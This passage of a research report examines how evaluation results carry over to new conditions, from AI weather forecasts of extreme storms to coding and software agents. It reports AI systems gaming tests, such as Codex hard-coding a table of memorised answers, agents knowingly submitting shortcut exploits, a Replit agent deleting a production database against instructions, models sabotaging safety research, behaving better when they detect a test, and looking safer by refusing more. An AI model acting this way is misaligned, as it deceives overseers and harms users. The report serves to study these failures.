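The models did better when strong cyclones were removed from the training data for only one basin. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still predicted that the test storms there would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in that basin, they did about as well as the fully trained models. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the inputs implicitly encode a storm's location and the network could therefore have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.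 The remaining gap may be due to the smaller number of strong storms in training, since Western Pacific cyclones accounted for about half of the samples removed in the worldwide version.

They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical rule that links wind and pressure in a cyclone. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, neither the fully trained models nor those trained without strong cyclones followed this rule, and the fully trained ones were not noticeably better. A test of physical consistency would therefore not have identified the models that missed the strongest storms.

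The experiment covers one weather model and one type of extreme event. The researchers chose FourCastNet partly because it takes relatively little computing power to train, though each of the 25 copies still took about a week on four high-end processors. They expect other AI weather models to have the same difficulty because they learn in a similar way, but they call the wider implications speculative.

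### Record rainfall in Dubai

A later case shows how hard it is to tell whether an event is new to a model. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours over an area 100 kilometres across. The highest value for the same area in the models' training data was 33 millimetres.

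Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted peaks of more than 50 millimetres. FuXi, another AI model, got the timing and location about right but predicted less than 33 millimetres. Judging by local records alone, GraphCast and AIFS seem to have generalised from weaker storms to a much stronger one.

However, the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with at least as much rain. The researchers conclude that the models probably learned from these storms, a process they call *translocation*. They found no evidence of *extrapolation*, or learning to predict a strong storm from weaker ones. This agrees with the cyclone experiment, in which training on strong storms in one ocean helped with predicting strong storms in another, but training on weak storms did not help with predicting strong ones.

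The evidence is less direct this time, because nobody retrained GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which would have been very expensive. It comes instead from analysing which parts of the map influenced the prediction for Dubai and from training a model further on altered data. The practical lesson for evaluators is to search the whole training set for similar cases before calling a stressor new.

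### Newer forecasts of strong cyclones

AI weather models have continued to improve at forecasting cyclones, including strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each system produces about 50 forecasts per storm, which together give a probability for each possible position of the storm.

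For about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025, the strongest AI model, FGN, assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based system did. The AI models' lead in overall accuracy was also larger near cyclones than worldwide. One would expect a smaller lead near cyclones if these models could handle only common weather.

FGN and another AI model, GenCast, both underestimated the strongest winds in the earlier part of the forecast, while the physics-based system's error stayed below 10%. The underestimates may come partly from the training data, because ERA5 understates the peak winds of cyclones. The developers had trained both models further on other data with stronger winds, but the models' wind strengths remained close to those in ERA5.

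ERA5 is thus a proxy for the real weather, and it leaves out part of what makes cyclones dangerous. A standard test that also uses ERA5 as its reference partly rewards a model for repeating this error. Comparing forecasts with a separate record of observed storms avoids the problem.

Training aimed at a weakness can reduce it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model whose developers added a database of historical cyclones to the usual training data. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size had an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models, so its four-day forecast would be about as accurate as their three-day forecast. This is strong evidence that AI models can predict cyclone strength, but it does not show how they perform on storms stronger than any they have seen.

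Events that exceed every previous record come closer to such a test. The older type of model still does better on these, according to *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. AI models may do well on rare events that resemble something in their training data and worse on events that go beyond it, which would explain both the good results on recent cyclones and the poor ones on records. The experiments on FourCastNet and the analysis of the Dubai storm support that explanation, though a record for one place may still resemble events elsewhere in the training data.

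### Software agents with failing tools and untidy requests

A *software agent* is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's booking system. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and they used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent has to change bookings or issue refunds according to the company's rules. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

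The agents faced three stressors, one at a time:

- **Failing tools.** Some tool calls ran out of time or returned an error message.
- **Changed formats.** The tools gave the same information in another form. For instance, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the names of the data fields changed.
- **Reworded requests.** Another language model rewrote each task in five ways, imitating users who make typing errors, abbreviate words or write in fragments.

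Rabanser and colleagues calculated a retention ratio, capped at 1, for each stressor. When tools failed or formats changed, most models had ratios near 1 on τ-bench and high ratios on GAIA. These results are evidence against the view that systems with high benchmark scores generally break down when conditions change.

Reworded requests caused more trouble, but mainly on GAIA, where several of the leading models showed marked drops in accuracy. Most lost little accuracy on τ-bench. The newest models handled rewording modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording matters less on τ-bench because an airline task has only a few valid sequences of actions, so an agent that slightly misreads the request often still picks the right one. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and every later step then builds on the wrong results.

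Low sensitivity to wording is not always a good sign. The robot models performed almost as well when the researchers reworded the instruction because the models mostly ignored it. An agent has to read a GAIA question to answer it, so confusing wording can hurt its performance more.

The test of failing tools was milder than its fault rate suggests. Rabanser and colleagues gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, but in their published procedure the test software then repeats a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent receives an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. If the experiments followed this procedure, an agent that made 20 calls had only about a 35% chance of receiving any error. The high ratios are therefore good evidence of how agents handle occasional faults, but weak evidence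 of how they handle a tool that fails repeatedly.

The rewording test has a different problem, because a new wording can change a task's difficulty. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, which removes two reasoning steps. Other versions may have lost information and made the task harder. The filters the paper describes remove formatting errors and very short versions but do not check meaning. Some of the loss on GAIA could therefore come from the new questions rather than the agents.

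Small differences are also hard to interpret. With 26 tasks in τ-bench, each task accounts for almost 4 points of accuracy. The agents often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on the next, even though nothing had changed. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation by running each task five times under ordinary conditions. Without such repeats, an evaluator could mistake the variation for the effect of a stressor.

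The paper's main conclusion is that reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Its overall reliability score averages how consistent an agent's results are, how well it judges its own chances of success, and how well it copes with the three stressors. Since two of the stressors caused little loss for most models, the slow progress reflects inconsistency and poor self-assessment more than fragility under changed conditions.

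Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability needs no separate measure because more capable models will become reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. An agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails on a different tenth each time.

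The researchers argue that their measures could have given early warning of real incidents, such as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite an instruction not to. For example, a rewording test might have shown whether the agent followed that instruction when it was phrased differently. This is plausible, but the researchers matched the incidents to their measures afterwards and did not test the systems involved.

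The three stressors may also not have been new to the agents. The companies do not publish their full training methods, but failed calls and varied formats are so common in software that training probably included many of them. This makes no difference to a user whose tools sometimes time out, but it matters to a company about to reorganise its database or move to a new version of a tool. The study did not include either change, and good results on timeouts and renamed fields may not carry over to them.

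## Coding agents and the tests they cannot see

A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes a program from a developer's description, runs it and revises it until it seems to work. The developer can check a short function by reading it, but an agent can produce tens of thousands of lines in a few hours, more than anyone is likely to review. Developers therefore rely mostly on a *test suite*, a set of automatic checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. The share of tests passed becomes the proxy for whether the program meets the description. Agents can usually see these tests and run them after each revision, so they optimise the proxy directly.

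### How SpecBench measures the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 programming tasks to measure how misleading this proxy can be. The tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, starter code and a visible test suite in which each test checks a single feature. A hidden suite, which the researchers use only to score finished programs, tests the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. The researchers also wrote a reference program for each task that passes both suites, which shows that all the tests can be satisfied together.

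The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, a standard query language. The visible tests check separately whether the program can pick out columns (SELECT), link two tables (JOIN), group rows (GROUP BY) and keep only the groups that meet a condition (HAVING). A hidden test might require the program to link a table of employees to a table of departments, group the employees by department and keep the departments with an average salary above 50,000.

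Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each command. Each piece worked alone, but the grouping code could not find columns that came from the linked table. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones:

gap = 100% − 35% = 65 percentage points

Its retention ratio is 0.35. The task has only 11 hidden tests, so one more correct query would narrow the gap by about nine points.

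### Full marks on the visible tests

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode, which they paired with several other companies' models. A *search method* decided which version of the program the agent should work on next. The method AIDE branches out from the version with the highest visible score. Linear revises one version repeatedly and returns the last revision. Autoresearch also works along a single line but keeps the version with the highest visible score.

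Most combinations of agent and search method scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden scores was about 43 to 48 points with all three search methods. Codex had its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. No search method was best for every agent, and the method mattered less than the model's capability.

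More searching did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap never reached zero, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. Gaps in the worst tenth of runs often grew too. The same team found a similar pattern in an earlier study, in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks where a program ran faster in isolation but did not speed up the training of a full model rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. As with over-optimised reward models, further optimisation kept producing gains that existed only on the proxy.

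The gap also tended to be larger for larger programs. According to the paper's abstract, it grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives about 27 points, and applies that figure to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. A reader of the abstract could therefore mistake a trend in the worst runs for a trend in typical ones. The average gap grew as well, but the paper does not give a rate.

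The trend has an R² of 0.21, so program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. If the trend is an ordinary fitted line, knowing a program's size would reduce the typical error in predicting its gap by only about 11%, because √(1 − 0.21) is 0.89. Size is a better guide to the largest gap, which was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000.

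Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of tests. But their own visible test suites hardly grew with task size. Small tasks had an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and large tasks had 54 for 45,600 lines, so the number of tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one. A developer who wrote more tests for larger programs might see a weaker trend. The programming language may also contribute, since most small tasks use Python and no large ones do.

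### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap". They argue that the specification requires every combination in the hidden tests, so a program that meets it should pass both suites. On their view, a positive gap means that the agent has gamed the visible suite. But a gap can also appear because the agent was unable to make the features work together. The reference program shows only that the task is possible, not that every agent can do it. Code that groups rows correctly is also progress towards the target, even if it fails after a join. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that the SQL failure was not deliberate reward hacking.

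Their results on model capability fit the second explanation well. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but worse on the hidden tests, as one would expect if combining features is the harder skill. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports the opposite trend on tasks whose tests contradict their written specification. An agent can pass such a task only by violating the specification, and more capable models generally did so more often, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The opposite trends suggest that SpecBench's gap and ImpossibleBench's cheating rate measure different things.

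A program can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones when nobody has optimised it against the visible tests. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), one system wrote repairs for faulty software and another wrote tests for them. Before any repairs were revised in response to those tests, 229 passed them, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. The fault could lie in the repairs or in the generated tests.

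Zhao and colleagues make a similar comparison for their task of building a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. They tested a compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and without using SpecBench's tests. The table compares it with two programs from a single Codex run and an invented program that does nothing.

| C compiler | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
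|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, table of memorised answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Codex, earlier genuine attempt | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Claude's compiler, built without these tests | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |
| Program that does nothing (invented) | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Claude's compiler is by far the best of the four, but it has a larger gap than the half-working attempt, and ranking the four by gap alone would put the useless program first.

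Nearly all of the Claude compiler's failures on the hidden tests came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Its developers had relied on an older standard suite of more than 900 valid programs, which doesn't check whether a compiler rejects invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues count these failures as reward hacking against that suite, but a gap in test coverage would explain them equally well. About half of the hidden tests came from the same suite, so they were not held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150 of those, it passed about 66% of the rest.

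The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the SQL task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could apparently combine the features once the tests rewarded it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help when an agent is able to combine features but lacks a signal to do so, and that some combinations are hard to build.

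A hidden test can also fail a correct program by checking for something that isn't in the description. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of software repairs, are broken, partly for this reason. SpecBench's reference programs do not rule out this problem, because whoever wrote them may have known about requirements that the specification leaves unclear.

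### Identifying deliberate cases

The program of memorised answers is a clear case of gaming. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and printed the stored answer, so it failed every hidden test. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written the genuine 7,900-line compiler shown in the table. AIDE selected the memorised answers because their visible score was higher, so the search method and the model both contributed to the gaming.

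Such exploits were rare among the programs that Zhao and colleagues classified. Most of the failures came from features that worked only in isolation or from missed edge cases. A large gap is therefore a reason to inspect the code, but it does not by itself show that an agent cheated.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with human review on smaller programming problems. On 145 problems with sound tests, three coding agents produced nine solutions that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four of the nine were honest attempts, three used a rule of thumb that worked only for some inputs, and two had hard-coded answers. Three other rule-of-thumb solutions passed the hidden tests. The hidden tests therefore failed some honest attempts and missed some shortcuts, though these numbers are small. Hard-coding was much more common when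 the visible tests were faulty. Codex did it on four of nine such problems, compared with one of the 145 with sound tests.

A stricter approach is to read the record of what the agent did. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to judge 3,810 successful attempts. They call a pass "unearned" if the work does not show the intended ability. They call it a violation only if there is also evidence of a specific exploit, the agent's intent, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In many of the violations on SWE-bench Pro, the agent found the official solution in the project's stored history.

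The violation rate there rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its later model Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had no violations. The models did not all run under the same conditions, and a model that stops using an exploit may fail the task and drop out of the count. Such dropouts explain only a small part of the fall, because on the 36 tasks both Fable models passed, the rates were still 67% and 11%. SpecBench tested agents older than these, so its results may not apply to the newest models.

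### Shortcuts that an agent can decline

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring choice by giving agents an optional shortcut. The agent must write a program that learns to make predictions from a table of artificial data. It sees a training set, a public test set and its program's score on the public set. The researchers also keep a hidden test set, on which the shortcut no longer works.

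They planted a different shortcut in each of three tasks:

- **Shared sources.** Several rows come from the same source, such as one user or device, and each source has its own fixed offset. The same sources appear in the training and public test data, so a program can look up the offset.
- **Near-duplicates.** Every public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same answer.
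- **No signal.** The answers are coin flips. No honest method can reliably exceed 50% accuracy, but a program can score higher by fitting the particular answers in the public test.

In the task with shared sources, about 40% of the variance in the answers comes from a pattern that holds for every source, 40% from each source's own offset and 20% from noise. If the total variance is 1, a program that learns only the general pattern has a typical error of about √0.6 = 0.77. A program that also looks up the offsets can approach √0.2 = 0.45 on the public test. The hidden test uses only new sources, whose offsets are unknown, so no program can reliably do better than 0.77 on it.

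Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents, with about 180 runs each. In half the runs, the instructions prohibited relying on leaked data, duplicates, shared sources or similar shortcuts. Two language models then judged whether each submitted program involved reward hacking.

| Agent | Judged as reward hacking, no rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
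| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

The judges found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs overall. The rate varied widely by task, from 82.5% with shared sources and 72.5% with near-duplicates to 16.3% where there was no signal. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

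These rates still reflect more than the agents' choices. The researchers told the judges to count "ordinary optimization" that produces a program with the expected gap between public and hidden scores. An agent might try several standard methods and keep the one with the best public score. If that method predicts each row from the most similar training rows, it will exploit the near-duplicates even if the agent never noticed them. Learning the real pattern was also hard in the smallest datasets. With 100 rows, the shared-source task has only 20 sources from which to learn a pattern involving 50 features. Across all three tasks, the rate was 70.7% with 100 rows and 47.9% with 100,000.

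The agents' own text gives better evidence of choice. Both judges found reward hacking in 681 of the 1,258 runs. A further language model classified 404 of those 681 as runs in which the agent's text identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. So in about a third of all runs, well below the headline rate but still a large number, the agent apparently recognised the problem and submitted the program anyway. Prasad and colleagues also report awareness in 92% of the 681, but that figure includes runs in which the agent made only general remarks about overfitting. The true share could be higher than a third, because an agent may notice a shortcut without mentioning it.

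### What instructions change

The rule against shortcuts lowered the average rate of shortcut use on BAITBENCH by only about 6 points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, but four of the seven agents showed no clear change, and DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance. The rule had more effect on how agents described their work. In matched runs where an agent used the shortcut both with and without the rule, the share in which it openly questioned the shortcut's validity rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not help.

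Agents may also use visible tests after a developer tells them not to. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models passed 213 to 230 more of the 854 individual tests when they could see all the tests than when they had only the task description. When they could see the tests but were told not to use them, they still passed 211 to 227 more.

Some instructions have worked much better. Zhong and colleagues told models to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification. On short programming problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a looser instruction to 1% under this one. On larger software repairs, it fell only from 66% to 54%. It fell to 9% on those repairs when the agent could also end the task by flagging it for a person, though this option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The instruction may have worked better here than in BAITBENCH because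 a contradictory test is easier to recognise than a misleading pattern in data, and because the agent had an acceptable alternative to passing.

Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had lost useful feedback. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored ordinary performance, though agents could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

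## Whether trained safe behaviour carries over to new situations

Developers also train language models not to cheat, deceive people or help with harmful requests. They cannot show a model every situation it will meet, so they write or collect a limited set and reward good conduct in those. That reward is a proxy for good conduct everywhere. A common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, usually with a reward model. Much of this training uses short conversations, but a software agent may take many steps with files, email and other tools.

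*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that training for safe behaviour can fail. The training situations may cover too little for good behaviour to extend to others. The model may also learn the wrong motive in familiar situations, because several motives would lead to the rewarded behaviour (underspecification). For example, a model that never lies and a model that lies only when nobody can check may earn the same reward.

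### Rules that training did not demonstrate

Baines and colleagues tested both problems with an invented job in which a language model picks a ship and crew for a trading run. The model can follow a charter of seven rules or take the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained models on many documents about the charter, a stage called *midtraining* because it comes between general pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on worked examples of only five of the rules.

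The models learned those five rules fully. On cases that depended on the other two rules, the largest model chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated documents instead of the charter documents. For a smaller model, the charter documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the other two rules without showing anyone following them.

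To study motives, the researchers fine-tuned models on examples where the charter and the lowest price always favoured the same crew. In tests where the two conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. Those 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that could distinguish between the two motives.

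In chat tests, both versions showed knowledge of the charter, and their answers stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about equally often. A developer who checked the model's priorities by asking about them would have missed the change.

The job is fictional, and Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use different methods. Arbitrary shipping rules may also be harder to infer from one another than rules against different kinds of lying. But the experiment shows that a model can describe a rule correctly and still not apply it.

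### Good conduct in chat, misconduct in agentic tasks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training, where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

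*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) summarises a finding that standard RLHF safety training on ordinary chat prompts made a misaligned model behave well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. The chat evaluations resembled the safety training, so they served as a standard test, and the agentic tasks were the stressor.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, which is called *inoculation prompting*. A model trained with inoculation prompting still learns to cheat on the tests. The idea is that it does not also learn to break rules in general, because cheating was allowed.

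*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that had not learned to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also tried to replicate the effect on open models, but they found little misalignment on all but one of their tests and could draw no firm conclusion about inoculation. The effect is real in some settings, but its size depends heavily on the model and the training.

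Developers may be able to detect the problem early. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a measure of how far a model has learned to exploit its coding tests. Across saved versions of a model, the measure accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. Both rose during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. But the measure began to rise about 45 training steps before the misaligned answers did.

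Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as a way to help developers find flaws. The model's answers then endorsed cheating, even when it was challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents (higher is worse). As with the shipping charter, the model's stated views predicted its later behaviour poorly.

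### Problems that standard safety questions miss

A remedy may also remove misbehaviour from the usual tests but leave some of it elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and programs with undisclosed security flaws. Training on the flawed programs alone makes these models give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. The researchers asked the models trained on the mixture such questions, both in their usual form and with formatting that resembled the flawed-code data.

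| Model and share of flawed code in its training | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, form resembling the flawed-code data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Adding the good examples afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on flawed code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the usual questions and to 0.41% on questions that resembled the flawed-code data. The second rate is still about ten times the first, but far below the rates in the table.

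Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that described this behaviour. When later given the same prompt with unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time. It gave none under two similar prompts that asked for ordinary or correct answers. Users would rarely send the exact training prompt, so the practical risk in this case may be small. The rate was 21.6% when the false answers used in training came from a different model, but that setup is less like the reinforcement learning that companies use. Dubiński and colleagues still consider such remedies useful because they also reduce misbehaviour under the conditions that trigger it.

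### Why safe conduct may be harder to transfer than skill

An agent's ability to do tasks may carry over to new ones more easily than its ability to do them safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained some models to imitate a teacher that worked safely and others to imitate one that ignored safety. Both groups learned their training tasks about equally well, but the models with the safe teacher were considerably worse at imitating it on new tasks. The researchers attribute this to the complicated way in which safe behaviour depends on the task. For example, deleting files is correct when an agent is clearing a temporary folder, but harmful when the folder holds the only copy of a company's records.

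Even a useful addition to an agent can make it less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that when agents were given harmless *skills* (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work), the success rates of five models on one benchmark rose by 2.7 to 10 percentage points, but their rates of unsafe action rose by 8.5 to 21 points. Of 151 runs with no detected violation before the change, 50 had one afterwards, though some of these may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Greater ability to finish harmful tasks does not fully explain the increase, because nearly half of the newly unsafe runs contained a violation without achieving the harmful goal.

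There is also good evidence that safe behaviour can survive further training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on 144 tasks with simulated tools and scored safety and helpfulness separately. The researchers expected later training for helpfulness to undo much of the safety training, but 84% of the safety gains remained. This does not show whether safe behaviour extends to a new kind of task.

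### Automated researchers and the tests kept from them

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested transfer directly as part of a search for better safety training. They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten problems, including deceiving users, flattering them and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions.

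A method's score on each of the three benchmarks was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 40% to 70% closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three shares, so a method that improved two benchmarks but left the third unchanged scored zero. This discouraged fixes that worked on only one benchmark.

Chen and colleagues hid two further kinds of test from the agents. The first was another benchmark for each problem, which the agents' instructions never mentioned. The method with the best visible score beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten problems. The second was an audit using *Petri*, a tool in which one language model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the result. The methods beat the untrained model in almost all of these audits.

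The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to audit, but they did not use the audit results to choose anything. In the main experiments, the audits therefore meet this report's definition of a held-out stressor more fully than the hidden benchmark does. However, both tests stayed close to the original problem. For example, if the visible benchmarks measured lying under pressure, the hidden one measured the same behaviour in new scenarios, not lying on instruction. For some problems, the hidden benchmark was a separate part of a visible one.

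Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When the agents worked on a single benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page mislead a model, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two unseen benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other, making the model worse. A larger experiment on disguised harmful requests gave a similar result, with almost no average change on unseen benchmarks.

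Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different points in the visible-score ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement in audit results came in the lower half of the benchmark ranking. In the upper half, higher benchmark scores brought little or no gain in the audits, which resembles the levelling off in some models of Goodhart's law. With only four methods for each problem, the researchers could not tell whether the gains had stopped or merely slowed.

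A model can look safer simply by refusing more requests. In a separate experiment on a model with 32 billion parameters, the agents optimised the audit scores directly, so the audits were no longer held out. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. The highest-scoring acceptable version reached 21.6, while the highest-scoring rejected version reached 48.0. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the refusal check. The increase in refusals could be small, since the version that scored 48.0 averaged only 1.9 on a refusal scale from 1 to 10.

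The main experiments used a less sensitive check for lost ability, which could miss a drop of about 10 points. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Their approach requires problems on which a benchmark can measure performance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger is greater in research that is hard to check, where AIs doing the research could make systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice. Success on ten well-studied problems is weak evidence that AIs would avoid such errors.

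### When a model recognises the test

A situation can be new to a model and still look like a test, perhaps because the story is implausible or the evidence of wrongdoing is too convenient. If the model behaves well only when a situation looks like a test, even a held-out test will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use. Safety training could encourage this, because if every training situation looks like a test, a model that behaves well only in apparent tests gets the same reward as one that always behaves well.

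OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, faced this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025). They trained OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written rules against *covert actions*, such as secretly withholding important information. The training reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them.

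Schoen and colleagues looked for statements in the models' written reasoning that the situation might be a test, and inserted or removed such statements to see whether they affected behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that this changed the rate of covert actions. The models acted covertly less often when they reasoned that they were being tested, so part of the measured improvement may come from recognising tests. This makes the drop in covert actions weaker evidence about ordinary use.

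Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' awareness of being tested. This changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction varied from model to model. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed statements about testing in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers.

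Counting how often a model mentions testing can also miss cases where it detects a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model would correctly pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects their behaviour.

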